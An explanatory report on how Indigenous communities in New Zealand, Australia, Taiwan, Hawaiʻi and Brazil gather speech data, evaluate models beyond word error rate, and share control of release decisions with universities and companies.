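When someone records a phrase by reading it from a screen, the checker only has to hear whether they read it correctly. Listening to 300 hours of these phrases at normal speed would take one person seven or eight working weeks. Interviews with elders take longer because they have no script, so a specialist must transcribe them or correct a machine's draft, and recognise the regional expressions in them. Small inconsistencies in the transcripts can matter too. Leoni and colleagues suspect that their model had trouble with long numbers partly because some transcripts had spaces after the commas and others did not.

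The specialists also decide whose speech suits a given purpose. For a tool that gives learners a native speaker's sound to imitate, they pick archive recordings that have it. For a tool that must transcribe anyone who calls in to a radio show, they balance men and women, old and young, native speakers and learners, and speakers from different tribes. An engineer who does not know the language could balance gender and age from a spreadsheet, but could not hear which elder's phrasing a learner ought to copy.

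Staff also remove offensive or unsuitable recordings before training. Knowledge that is not open to everyone stays in the archive, and the station shares it only with people entitled to it. Because the station holds both the archive and the training set, it can leave a story out of training without destroying the archived recording. The United Nations article on consent argues that some knowledge should never be digitised. Once a station has recorded community gatherings, it is too late for that, so the safeguard depends on the judgement of the people who listen to the tapes.

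Te Hiku has since gathered speech from outside its own archive, under conditions set by others. In December 2023 it signed an agreement with RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, which had never before opened its archive for AI development. Ngā Taonga, the national audiovisual archive that looks after RNZ's old recordings, then held an online meeting and spoke in person with individuals and iwi. According to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), the three organisations agreed that nobody would make money from access to the recordings, that Te Hiku would receive only material already broadcast and free of restrictions, and that it could not reuse the material beyond what they had agreed. They also required a review of whether the tools handled dialects better and correctly transcribed names that have fallen out of use. This partly solves the problem of speakers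 who have died, because relatives and tribes can set limits on how recordings are used even when they cannot be sure what the speaker would have consented to.

The station's training data grew from about 400 hours for the early models to 5,000 by 2024. Some of the growth came from English recordings and artificially mixed speech, so the increase does not measure how much Māori people contributed.

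### Yarning with Aboriginal English speakers

People speak carefully when they read sentences from a screen, so linguists who want to know how people talk to each other need another method. In Australia, some use yarning, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) explains why yarning suits speakers of Aboriginal English, the variety of English that around 80 per cent of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people use.

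Ordinary research interviews work badly with many of these speakers. They tend to find direct questions awkward or offensive, and some will agree with a non-Indigenous questioner without fully understanding the question, which linguists call gratuitous concurrence. People who feel judged may also switch to standard Australian English, which leaves the researcher with recordings of the wrong variety.

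A yarning session has no prepared questions. People talk and tell stories in a group, which makes them less self-conscious than sitting opposite a researcher and fits a cultural rule of putting the group before the individual. Glenys Collard, a Nyungar researcher from the south-west of Western Australia, led earlier work of this kind, in which the community's ways of doing things shaped where the sessions took place, who took part and how they were recorded. The recordings contain everyday language, with speakers following each other's stories.

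The recordings also captured accounts of dispossession, trauma and death by suicide. People say such things because the setting is safe, which depends partly on no outsider hearing the tape. Collard and her colleague Celeste Rodríguez Louro keep the recordings closed. When Google funded a project to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English, they told the company from the start that they would not use unstructured yarning.

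The replacement was a compromise. An Indigenous-owned company designed prompts and storyboards on general topics to get people talking while steering them away from sensitive ones. Contributors are paid to record at home. Before the data goes to anyone else, a team of Indigenous research assistants under Collard screens the audio and transcripts and erases stories about particular people and places, Indigenous knowledge, trauma or loss.

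Te Hiku can leave a sensitive interview out of a training set and still keep it for the family. The Australian team expects to release its corpus openly, subject to further advice from an Indigenous committee, so it has to cut such material or avoid eliciting it. How freely people can talk while being recorded therefore depends on who will keep the recording. Yarning would probably produce better conversational training data than prompts do, but only for a developer whom speakers would trust with their most painful memories.

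### Open recordings of Taiwan's Formosan languages

Common Voice, a platform run by the non-profit Mozilla, takes the opposite position, that speech data should be free for anyone to use. Contributors supply short sentences, others read them aloud, and two more people check each recording. Sentences must be in the public domain and have fewer than 15 words, and readers are asked not to miss, change or add a word.

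Taiwan's Indigenous peoples speak the Formosan languages. *Common Voice across borderless waters*, a page from the Taiwanese government office PDIS, counts 16 languages and 42 dialects. In February 2025, the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla expands volunteer led push for inclusive AI in Taiwanese Indigenous languages* announced recordings in eight: Atayal, Bunun, Paiwan, Rukai, Oponoho, Teldreka, Seediq and Sakizaya. Local Indigenous language teachers had recorded more than 60 hours, with help from Mozilla's volunteers in Taiwan and from Wikimedia.

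In the Paiwan collection of Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), 27 people recorded 14.8 hours of speech. That is about 33 minutes each, over four times the Kōrero Māori average. Their 10,938 recordings cover only about 2,200 sentences, so about five different people read each sentence on average. The collection comes already split into sets for training and testing models, but the split uses only a fifth of the checked recordings, and the training set has 761 clips, about one hour of speech. Developers can use the other recordings too, but they have to keep the same sentence from appearing in both training and testing, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

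The clips are also unevenly spread across dialects. Eastern Paiwan accounts for 70 per cent, Southern Paiwan for 12 per cent and a single speaker of Northern Paiwan for 4 per cent. No clips are labelled as Central Paiwan, the fourth dialect, though 14 per cent have no dialect label.

The sentences came from state school textbooks, with the education ministry's permission. During recording, the organisers found nonsensical passages and spelling mistakes. The platform gave them no way to correct the text beforehand, so the speakers recorded it anyway. The same thing happened with Sakizaya, for which Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* has 803 sentences, nearly three quarters of them from the textbooks. Nearly 99 per cent of the Paiwan clips passed the two-person check, but that check only covers whether the voice matches the text, so it cannot catch errors in the text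 itself. Te Hiku's specialists, who answer to the language community and control the text, could have fixed or dropped the faulty sentences.

Mozilla releases the collection under CC0, a legal tool with which a rights holder permanently waives their rights in a work. The download page forbids users to identify speakers or share the files again, but no Paiwan body can refuse a company that wants to train a product on the recordings, ask for a share of the income or withdraw permission later. A Paiwan studio recruited the readers and Indigenous teachers did much of the recording, but the project is not community-led, because the community does not control the release. The director of Common Voice nevertheless calls it the communities' own project, and the UN article describes the Formosan work as community-led data creation.

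The harshest criticism of this model comes from Mahelona (2022), who, in slides for the talk *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, compared giving data to Common Voice with the taking of artefacts for museums in the eighteenth century, and argued that privileged groups may gain more than others from anything open to all. Te Hiku doesn't object to openness as such. It built its first speech recogniser with Mozilla's open-source software, and its Kōrero Māori app is open source, but it doesn't share the voice recordings openly.

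The museum comparison fits Paiwan less well than it would fit Te Hiku's archive. Schoolbook sentences are already public and contain no restricted knowledge, so the speakers gave up less than an iwi would by opening its elders' interviews. In return, any Paiwan programmer can download the recordings without asking, and the collection will survive if the organisers lose interest. But the speakers cannot take back their voices or stop their language from being used in products they may dislike. Mozilla began exploring a licence with more community control in 2021, but it still released the Paiwan data under CC0 in March 2026.

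### What each kind of speech leaves out

Recordings of people reading aloud, whether in Kaitaia or Taiwan, are easy to label but lack the interruptions, unfinished sentences and answers to questions found in conversation. Te Hiku's software later missed words when a second person began to speak, and the team had to make training examples by joining recordings of different speakers. Adding broadcast interviews and yarning would supply these features of conversation, but it would require many hours of transcription and carry a much greater risk of exposing someone's private life.

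Whether to record elders or learners depends on who will use the tool. Only learners were numerous enough to fill the Kōrero Māori campaign, and a tool meant for them ought to recognise their accents. But a station that wants to transcribe its grandparents' generation, and to teach the sound of their speech, cannot let learners' pronunciation become the standard. Te Hiku dealt with this by starting with software trained on the campaign's read recordings. In their talk *Indigenous ASR*, Mahelona and Jones (2020) reported that this software was already speeding up the transcription of native speakers. Staff can correct the draft transcripts and train on them, which shifts the training data back towards elders' speech. About 90 hours of the campaign's recordings, with accents from around the country, later helped to repair a model that had begun to misspell words spoken with northern pronunciation.

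Payment changes who takes part, because people with two jobs have less time to volunteer. Te Hiku's contributors were unpaid apart from the one group prize, which comes to less than $17 per hour of speech, although public money funded the project. Hutchinson and colleagues treat payment as one of the benefits of the Aboriginal English project, in a country where Indigenous people's median income is around 23 per cent lower than that of others. Common Voice relies on volunteers, but a Wikimedia recording subsidy and a Mozilla fund supported the Paiwan work, and Mozilla Common Voice's *Call for Applications* offers honoraria to approved community organisers. Unpaid work is easier to defend when contributors can expect their own community to benefit. Te Hiku's contributors had that promise from a station their iwi own, while an unpaid Common Voice reader may be helping any company that downloads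 the file.

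## Who decides whether a model is good enough to release?

Te Hiku Media measures each new version of its speech recogniser on a set of Māori sentences that its staff compiled for testing. Leoni and colleagues report that the word error rate on this test fell from 27 to 10 per cent while the training data grew about twelvefold, to 5,000 hours. Te Hiku also switched from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to a newer kind of network called Conformer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone. In RNZ's 2024 announcement of its archive agreement, Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, put accuracy at 92 per cent, which would mean a word error rate of about 8 per cent if he was using the term in its usual sense. An *IEEE Spectrum* article, reposted by Telkom University as *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), gives a lower accuracy, 82 per cent, for speech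 that switches between Māori and English.

These figures helped the station compare versions, but it could not decide which to release from the figures alone. In one update, the error rate fell but the software became worse for the people it was meant to serve.

### An update that lost the northern "wh"

In interviews, the older model transcribed the first speaker, left out the second, and resumed when the first spoke again. To study this, the data specialists made a one-hour test from *Ngā Take o Te Taitokerau*, the station's radio news. A segment lasts about four minutes and usually has a presenter and two interview clips, so the voice changes several times. The specialists corrected the transcripts by hand and compared them with the model's, once for whole segments and once for pieces of under a minute, because a model may transcribe short clips well and long ones badly. Engineers then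 trained a new version on recordings of different speakers joined together.

The new version handled speaker changes better and had a lower word error rate, but the language specialists found a problem when they read its transcripts. Native speakers in the Far North commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", where the standard sound is "f". They pronounce *whakarongo* (to listen) as "hakarongo", but people still spell it *whakarongo*. Earlier models had always transcribed this pronunciation with the correct spelling, but the new one did so only some of the time. It transcribed *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which joins the word for a dance to the word for ahead and makes no sense.

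The specialists also found that the model had begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two short words that mark tense at the start of a sentence. Earlier versions had been much better at telling them apart.

Word error rate barely distinguishes these faults. "Haka mua" counts as two errors, one wrong word and one added word, while *ko* in place of *kua* counts as one. The metric adds both to the same total as every misheard name and dropped particle.

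### Two readings of one report

Two groups at Te Hiku read the report on each new version. Three or four data scientists and engineers look at the numbers. Two or three data and language specialists compare the model's sentences with the correct ones, and sometimes find that a version with a better score produces worse Māori. Then everyone meets to discuss which faults matter and what to do about them.

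The specialists have more power at that meeting than the other groups. If they do not think a version is ready, the station works on it further before using it. Engineers judging by the numbers alone would probably have released the new version, because it fixed the fault they had set out to fix and lowered the error rate.

Native speakers have a weaker role in many other speech projects. In *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), Kikuyu speakers helped the developers tell corrupted spellings from genuine accent marks, and a Kalenjin speaker confirmed that labels such as "pause" in the transcripts were notes, not spoken words. This review improved the data but did not in itself give the speakers a say in whether to release the model. The developers say this kind of review is no substitute for broad community governance.

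Te Hiku's specialists are staff, however, and nobody in the five iwi votes on a release. The specialists' authority rests on the station's ownership and their knowledge of the language, so two or three people judge the model on behalf of everyone who will use it. The station answers to the Far North, and a model that passes in Kaitaia may fail in other regions, which have their own versions of the same word. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) gives "w'akarongo" for Taranaki, "whakarono" for Tūhoe and "whakaroko" for Ngāi Tahu.

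Outside checks can help, such as the dialect review in the station's agreement with RNZ. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes another, a plan by its Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound to run a sample of its holdings through Te Hiku's tool and compare the results with human transcripts. The sample was meant to challenge the tool with other dialects, recordings of varying quality, and chants and songs. Neither RNZ nor the archive can stop Te Hiku from releasing a model, though both can decline to use it or to share more recordings.

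### Which faults block a release

Te Hiku sorts faults by how they affect the language and its speakers. Leoni and colleagues describe this in terms of "necessary" and "sufficient" conditions. A model must meet the necessary conditions before release, whatever its score. If its output is imperfect but sufficient, Te Hiku can release it and fix the fault later.

The specialists judged the confusion of *ko* and *kua* acceptable and left it for a later version. After checking the audio against both transcripts, they concluded that either word made a grammatical sentence and that the mistake was unlikely to upset speakers. The "wh" fault blocked the release. It produced nonsense when people from the station's own iwi spoke normally, so the model no longer represented the community it was for.

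This rule makes sense for a station that exists to keep a language alive, but other users might rank the errors differently. *Ko* and *kua* mark tense, so swapping them could leave a grammatical sentence that misleads a reader about when something happened. Someone using the transcript as evidence might worry about that more than about "haka mua", which any reader of Māori would spot as a mistake. The rule works at Te Hiku partly because the people applying it know what the transcripts are for.

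Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, propose a more formal version. They argue that word error rate treats all errors as equal and assumes there is one correct transcript. They want community members to judge whether an error is minor, changes the meaning, erases someone's identity, offends or does harm in context, and they want developers to publish a score weighted by those judgements alongside the word error rate. In Māori, for example, *keke* means cake, *kēkē* means armpit and *kekē* means to creak, according to the *IEEE Spectrum* article, so a missing long vowel can be a trivial slip or produce a different word. Cunningham and colleagues have not tested their framework on a working system, whereas Te Hiku's simpler rule has stopped a real release.

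### A constructed example

A model's score can improve while the model still gets a dialect wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 words, 40 of them dialect forms such as "hakarongo", and each wrong word counts as one error.

| Words in the test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 words | 100 errors (10%) | 80 errors (8%) |
| The 40 dialect forms | 0 errors (0%) | 30 errors (75%) |
| The other 960 words | 100 errors (10.4%) | 50 errors (5.2%) |

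Someone who saw only the first row would release the new model. That would be the right choice for speakers who use none of the dialect forms, because their errors halve. But for northern speakers, the software now gets three out of four characteristic words wrong. The overall rate barely reflects this because those words make up only 40 in every 1,000, so they can't change it by more than four percentage points.

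The choice between the models depends on how bad a dialect error is compared with an ordinary one. If a dialect error counts *w* times as much, the old model's weighted total is 100 and the new model's is 50 + 30*w*. These are equal when *w* is 5/3, or about 1.7, so a community that thinks a dialect error is twice as bad as any other should keep the old model. Word error rate counts all errors equally, which sets *w* to 1. Anyone who releases a model based on that score alone has accepted this weight, usually without discussing it.

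Leoni and colleagues give no separate error rate for northern forms, so nobody outside the station can tell how close the real case came to these proportions. *Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects* (2025) shows that dialect words can be counted separately. It used lists of regional Bengali words to check how often each model wrote them correctly. A model trained only on standard Bengali did worst in every region, often leaving out a dialect word or replacing it with the standard word that sounded closest. The researchers warn that making the lists and marking up the transcripts takes a lot of manual work, which in a small language falls on the same few experts who are already transcribing.

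### The suspected cause and the repair

To make the model work in both languages, engineers had added 930 hours of transcribed English speech. Te Hiku's team suspected that this had weakened the link between a northern speaker's "h" sound and the spelling "wh", because English has many words like "happy", where the "h" sound is spelled "h".

This explanation is plausible but still a guess, because the team did not report training the same model without the English to see whether the fault went away. Removing the English would also have made the model worse at something the station wanted, since Māori radio often switches between the languages. The team instead added about 90 hours of regional speech from the Kōrero Māori campaign and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between Māori and English. The northern "wh" came back, and the word error rate improved again. Both kinds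 of data were added at the same stage, so it is hard to know which caused the improvements.

In the end, the station did not have to give up accuracy to accommodate dialect, though the specialists' veto required more time and another round of training. Their objection also fitted the station's wider aims. In NIRS News' *Maori led program shows how AI can keep Indigenous languages alive*, Jones says that one goal is to remove the influence of English on Māori, including on its pronunciation. A model that handled northern Māori poorly because it was trained on too much English would have worked against that goal.

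### The same fault in larger systems

Te Hiku's experience looks unusual mainly because someone noticed it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 well-known speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings of English in many accents. The recognisers handled mainstream American English well throughout, but their performance on minority accents sometimes got much worse from one generation to the next. In the most extreme case, the word error rate rose by 65 percentage points. The gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent narrowed reliably in only two of the eight sets.

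Metzger and colleagues offer an explanation close to the constructed example. Developers who are working on something else, such as adding languages, use standard tests to check that they have not broken what worked before. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations the developers reported took any account of accent diversity, so a new system that fails a minority accent can still pass. The 65-point figure comes from comparing systems from different organisations and choosing the accent with the highest error rate in each set. It illustrates what standard tests can miss, but it does not estimate the effect on a typical speaker.

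As with Baniwa, word error rate can make a model look worse than it is. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), a British study of speech recognition for public services, researchers tuned OpenAI's Whisper to regional accents. The tuned versions could have higher error rates than the original, though the researchers judged from the transcripts that these versions handled the accents better. The models had lost some general knowledge, and one transcribed "mutually assured destruction" as "neutrally assured destruction". A rule that only allows the release of versions with lower error rates could have blocked these models.

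Some commercial developers now use human judges for dialects as well. The *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains that many dialects have no standard spelling, so its developers used an AI judge during development but based their final dialect results on human ratings. Raters judged 64.7 per cent of the transcripts entirely correct. For speech without a standard spelling, this is a better measure than word error rate. But the company still decides what to do with the ratings.

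### A voice that passed and stayed unreleased

Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and Kingsley Eng, then his student, built a synthetic voice that speaks the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. They used 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings of the translator and teacher Ngaringi Katipa. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent. A professional language evaluator assessed its naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness during development. Finally, 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, tried to tell the synthetic voice from her real one. They succeeded 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

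In February 2026, Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* described the voice as still in testing but close to public release. By May it was ready for use, but Keegan had not released it. He and Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, were discussing who should be its guardian. The talks had begun by September 2025, when 1News interviewed him, so they had lasted at least eight months.

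Listeners can judge whether a synthetic voice sounds right, but the voice can be made to say anything, so the iwi have to decide who may use it and for what. Keegan thinks the university should not hold that power. More testing could not have shortened the delay, and in the meantime learners of the dialect go without a tool that already works.

### How often communities reach the training stage

Mushkani's atlas of 131 participatory AI projects gives some idea of how common such control is. It records the stages at which affected people could take part, and a project can count at more than one stage. People helped to formulate the problem in 85 projects, took part in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57. Fewer projects involved them in data collection (37), training (16) or model development (9).

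In at least 32 of the 57 projects where people helped to evaluate a system, they had no recorded part in training or developing it, because at most 25 projects recorded participation in those stages. Te Hiku's specialists found a fault by reading transcripts, and their finding led to a change in the training data. Where evaluation is not connected to training in this way, people can report a fault but must rely on someone else to fix it.

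A low count at the training stage isn't necessarily a failure. Te Hiku's language specialists did not need to design the network, and few speakers would want to. Projects are also more likely to write about their workshops than about a conversation over which recordings to add, so the atlas probably undercounts those conversations.

### Auditing a system that others built

Most Indigenous communities cannot stop the release of the AI systems they use, because companies elsewhere built them. Teachers in Hawaiʻi are in this position. Their schools have had to teach Hawaiian culture and language since 1987, and the state now encourages teachers to use AI. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* examined what would help these teachers check it.

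The researchers held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which has a Hawaiian immersion programme. All but one had used AI, and 15 had used it in teaching. The educators first discussed their experiences and worries. The researchers then showed them real output from ChatGPT and Gemini: a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a conversation with a simulated Captain Cook, and pictures of a Hawaiian classroom and a carved bamboo stamp. Finally, the educators designed tools for catching problems in output like this. Two groups sketched as many ideas as they could in eight to ten minutes, and the other two turned earlier ideas into storyboards.

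Half of the educators had already encountered biased or misleading output. They worried most about outright errors. One had found ChatGPT mixing up traditional stories about Māui, which pupils have to learn. Others objected to shallow treatment of Hawaiʻi, such as references to pineapples, which recall the plantations that helped colonise the islands. They also disliked American versions of Hawaiian history, pictures that didn't reflect the islands' mixed population, and portrayals of Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past.

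They proposed three kinds of tool. The first would show whose perspectives an answer included and whose were missing. The second would flag doubtful output, partly so that pupils could learn to do it themselves. The third, and most distinctive, came from the workshop with immersion teachers, who wanted to trace the genealogy of a source: who wrote it, who taught that person, and who taught the teacher. They needed more than an ordinary citation because Hawaiian stories and proverbs have several legitimate readings, and a reader decides whether to trust one by knowing which teacher it came from.

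The workshops also showed how much an audit depends on who does it. Most of the educators found the pineapple puzzle offensive, but some in one group saw no bias in it. That group had not heard of the carved stamp, so they could not have known the picture was wrong. Many teachers in Hawaiʻi have recently arrived from the mainland. The researchers therefore suggest letting newcomers flag output that worries them and sending it to someone with more cultural knowledge, a division of labour similar to the one at Te Hiku.

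The educators had much less power than Te Hiku's specialists. They could refuse to use an answer in class but had no way to make Google or OpenAI change a model, and they rarely asked for one. They wanted help with immediate decisions, such as whether a lesson plan was suitable for their pupils. The researchers set the exercises, combined the sketches into one design and chose what to do next, so although the study was called "co-design", it was closer to consultation than to co-creation. Two of the nine researchers were Native Hawaiian, and a local education organisation helped to recruit the teachers.

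The sample was small and consisted of volunteers from elementary schools on one island, who may have been more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. Nobody has yet tested whether the proposed tools would catch more errors. The team had planned to build a general auditing tool for Hawaiʻi's educators but dropped this plan after the workshops because it feared that one tool for every community would flatten the knowledge it was supposed to protect. Instead, it published a design for a browser extension, with a database of reports that the community would keep on its own machines. The teachers agreed that the community should control such a tool but disagreed about who that meant. One workshop wanted state education officials to oversee it, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred that each school run its own.

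## What changes when a university or company is the partner?

Te Hiku Media chose its own goal, recruited its own speakers and could hold back a model its specialists disliked. A university or company can supply money and engineers that most communities lack, but it often has its own goal. Three language projects show how much depends on the terms of the partnership. In Australia, Google and the University of Western Australia set out to improve speech recognition for Aboriginal English. In New Zealand, Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng of the University of Waikato built the synthetic Waikato-Maniapoto voice. In Brazil, IBM Research and the University of São Paulo made a writing assistant with speakers of Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language.

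| | Aboriginal English | Waikato-Maniapoto voice | Guarani Mbya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who began it | Google set the goal and sought out university linguists | Keegan, a Māori professor from the region | The researchers contacted communities, and one invited them in |
| Who paid | Google | Google, through a gift, and a company that donated hosting | A joint project of IBM Research and the university |
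| Who owns the data | Not Google | Three iwi are discussing guardianship with Keegan | The researchers took sentences from published works and do not share them without the communities' permission |
| Who decides on release | The researchers expect to publish the recordings, after more advice from an Indigenous committee | Keegan wants the iwi to decide | The researchers advise, and the communities have the final say |
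| What they built | Recording prompts and transcription rules, with no model reported | A working voice, unreleased in May 2026 | A prototype writing assistant with a weak translator |

### Google and Aboriginal English

Aboriginal English differs from standard Australian English in its sounds, grammar and vocabulary. Many speakers say "aks" for "ask", drop or add an "h", and use words such as *dardy* (good), from the Nyungar language. Better speech recognition would help them dictate messages, read voicemail, follow captions, and get through to bank or government call centres that use automated voices.

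Hutchinson and colleagues list nine risks before describing their design. The first four concern the finished software, and the rest concern how the project treats people.

| Risk | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| Speakers do not want or need the tool | Earlier research found practical benefits, and expert partners check the plans |
| It recognises only some varieties | The team records in several regions, from south-west Western Australia to Queensland |
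| Its errors make speakers think their speech is at fault | Reducing those errors is the project's main goal |
| It forces their words into standard spelling | Community members help to write the transcription rules |
| The project damages trust | Google works with linguists who already know the communities |
| It leaves the community out | The project has an Indigenous researcher, Indigenous staff and an advisory committee |
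| Recording distresses people | An Indigenous-owned company designs the prompts, and Indigenous staff screen the results |
| It ignores data sovereignty | Google does not own the recordings, and the committee advises on their governance |
| It fails to credit Indigenous knowledge | Contributors become co-authors |

The first safeguard is weaker than it looks because two of the paper's four authors carried out the earlier research, and one of them works for Google. The paper also acknowledges that there is little research on what speakers of Aboriginal English need. Some may prefer to switch to standard English when talking to a machine if that is faster, but still want their own English in messages to family.

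The advisory committee had its greatest leverage at the start. Before securing any funding, the researchers asked Aboriginal scholars in education, applied linguistics and language revival to join it. The university's ethics application included letters of support from these scholars and from the national institute for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander studies. If the scholars had refused, the application would have been much harder to approve. Since then the committee has advised on how to collect speech and what to ask speakers, and its views will inform the decision on open release. In Arnstein's terms this is placation, because none of the safeguards gives the committee a veto over the recordings or a vote on the speech recogniser that Google trains with them.

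Indigenous staff seem to have had more influence than the committee over how the work is done. Glenys Collard leads the screening team and is a co-author, and she and Celeste Rodríguez Louro ruled out unstructured yarning. Another Indigenous team chose 776 YouTube videos (111 hours) as examples for the first transcription rules. Under these rules, transcribers keep words from Aboriginal languages and add a translation, and they keep the sentence-ending tags "unna" and "inni". The team also plans to count accepted variants, such as "Blak" for "Black", as correct when it calculates the word error rate.

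Hutchinson and colleagues relied on YouTube's terms to use the videos. Those terms let users reproduce what others upload. Te Hiku refused to put its archive on YouTube, which Google owns, because of terms like these. The Australian team used the videos to write rules for transcribers, which is much less intrusive than training a commercial product on them, but the people in the videos had agreed only to the platform's standard conditions.

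Google does not own the recordings, but this too protects speakers less than it seems to. The research agreement lets Google use them, and the team expects to publish the collection, which would let other companies use it too. Ownership would matter more if the owner kept the collection closed and granted access case by case. The university's researchers persuaded Google to include a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property in the agreement, signed in November 2023. It commits both sides to "work collaboratively" to agree how far Australian protocols should apply. The clause gives the university a basis for objecting, but it does not settle which protocols apply or who prevails if the two sides disagree.

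Hutchinson and colleagues say the main limit was that Google set the technological goal, so Indigenous people could not fully control what the project was for. Their paper describes a design and reports no error rates, so it cannot show whether the software now serves speakers better.

### A gift from Google and one woman's voice

Google also paid for much of the Waikato-Maniapoto voice, but on very different terms. Keegan, who belongs to Waikato-Maniapoto and two other tribal groups, had wanted to make a dialect voice for years. Te Hiku had already made a synthetic voice with a northern accent. The University of Waikato's *A new reo Māori AI Voice* was a plan for a student project in the summer of 2024/25 to find out what the Waikato or Maniapoto iwi would need if they wanted one too, with Te Hiku as the outside partner.

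Google emailed Keegan one Saturday night to offer money he had not applied for, and he wondered whether it was a hoax. According to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025), it was an unrestricted gift for work on "Protocols for responsible Māori language technologies", and the amount is confidential but substantial. Keegan used it to employ Eng over the summer, along with Māori language experts. He also told *IEEE Spectrum*, in the article reposted by Telkom University, that the money let the project pay the speaker, Ngaringi Katipa, fairly, and that Google claimed no share of the result. Keegan had spent six months at Google's head office about 14 years earlier, working on a translation tool.

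Published accounts differ on how much Katipa recorded. The plan allowed for about 30 hours. *IEEE Spectrum* gives 7 hours and 45 minutes after cleaning, while Te Ao Māori News reports about ten hours a day, or roughly 2,200 sentences. The "a day" is probably a slip. At 7 hours and 45 minutes, 2,200 sentences would average just under 13 seconds each, which is reasonable for sentences read from a book, and ten hours would be a plausible total before cleaning.

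Even ten hours of recordings is little when developers often recommend hundreds. It was enough here partly because a synthetic voice only has to imitate one person, whereas Te Hiku's recogniser had to handle thousands of people with different accents and microphones. Like Te Hiku's contributors, Katipa read from prepared texts.

Eng also converted the text into phonemes, the separate sounds of a language, before giving it to the model. He used Māori pronunciation rules that he adapted from a free program called eSpeak NG. A model given only letters has to learn from the recordings that "wh" is a single sound and that a line over a vowel lengthens it. Eng tried both methods and found that phonemes worked far better.

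The choice of sentences helped too. The first four and a half hours came from books, where common words recur and rare ones may never appear. Keegan's brother Peter, an expert in Māori linguistics, then supplied a list of words and sentences, including very rare words. Eng compared three open-source systems and chose Piper, which gave the best results and can run offline on a local machine. Piper's training tools also let developers start from a voice trained on another language, which helps when recordings are scarce, but it is not clear whether Eng did this.

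The voice's word error rate of 6.78 per cent means something different from the rates for speech recognition. For a synthetic voice, evaluators usually have a listener or a program transcribe the speech, then compare the transcript with the original text. The rate therefore measures whether the words are clear, and if a program did the transcribing, some of the errors may be the program's own. It does not measure whether the voice sounds like someone from Waikato, which the professional evaluator and the 68 listeners were better placed to judge.

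Published accounts differ on who Keegan says legally owns the voice. 1News reported him as saying that the speaker cedes her right to it, while *IEEE Spectrum* reported him as saying that it belongs to Katipa. He thinks ownership is the wrong question. In his view, the voice came to Katipa through her ancestors and she protects it for her descendants, so her family and tribes (*iwi*) should share in its guardianship, or *kaitiakitanga*. This is why he opened the talks with her three iwi.

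The iwi could influence the release, but accounts of the project do not show them setting its purpose or choosing the speaker. Keegan and his colleagues, Māori researchers with ties to the region, did both. An unconditional gift leaves decisions to the recipient rather than the donor. In this case the recipient was a professor, who voluntarily shared the decisions with the iwi. The project also still depends on companies. Catalyst IT, a Wellington firm, donated one year of web hosting and the computing power to run the voice, after which someone else may have to pay.

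### A Guarani school that called a halt

The Brazilian researchers had no specific tool to deliver when they began contacting Indigenous groups in 2022. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Tenondé Porã community invited them in 2023, after a series of meetings. About 1,500 people live on its land at the edge of São Paulo, and most speak Guarani Mbya. The community asked the team to explore writing assistants with students at its high school.

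The team held 14 weekly workshops of two hours each. The students spoke Guarani Mbya fluently but were still learning to write it. Some said they used the language as a private code while playing the online game *Free Fire*. In the second workshop, the researchers showed the students a translator they knew was bad, to make the point that experts could fail and were incompetent in the students' own language. One of the best sessions used pictures of a recent Guarani protest over land rights and the clash with riot police that followed. Many students knew people who had been there, which probably made them keener to write.

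The assistant combined a dictionary, word completion, next-word suggestions and a translator. The students seldom accepted its suggestions, and many struggled with laptop keyboards because they were used to typing on phones. After a few sessions they began writing longer and more complex sentences, but the researchers thought the general setting had motivated them, so this is weak evidence that the software helped.

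The team built the translator by fine-tuning a German-to-English system on 3,155 pairs of sentences, mostly from the work of Robert Dooley, a linguist who specialises in Guarani Mbya. The system translated Guarani Mbya into English, and a commercial service turned the English into Portuguese. Raters judged about two thirds of 300 of its English translations to be wrong to some degree, and only 7 per cent to be good enough to use without editing.

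The easiest source of more sentences was the New Testament, which missionaries have translated into many Indigenous languages. A version of the translator trained on both sources scored better, even on sentences unrelated to the Bible. But the researchers found possible biblical language in 14 of its 300 test outputs. Some cases were doubtful, such as a mention of a bagel, but in one the translator turned three hunted tapirs into "three of the jesus". A tool that inserts scripture into people's sentences could be insulting to those whose ancestors lost land and customs to missions. Pinhanez and colleagues advised against releasing this version except in tightly controlled settings, and left the final decision to the communities.

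Beyond that translator, the team as a rule releases neither the language data nor the models, even to other AI researchers, and it tests its tools only with a community's explicit permission. It also tells communities what data and models it holds and what is wrong with them. Because the team withholds this material, outside researchers cannot check the results or build on the models, which is how weak translators usually improve.

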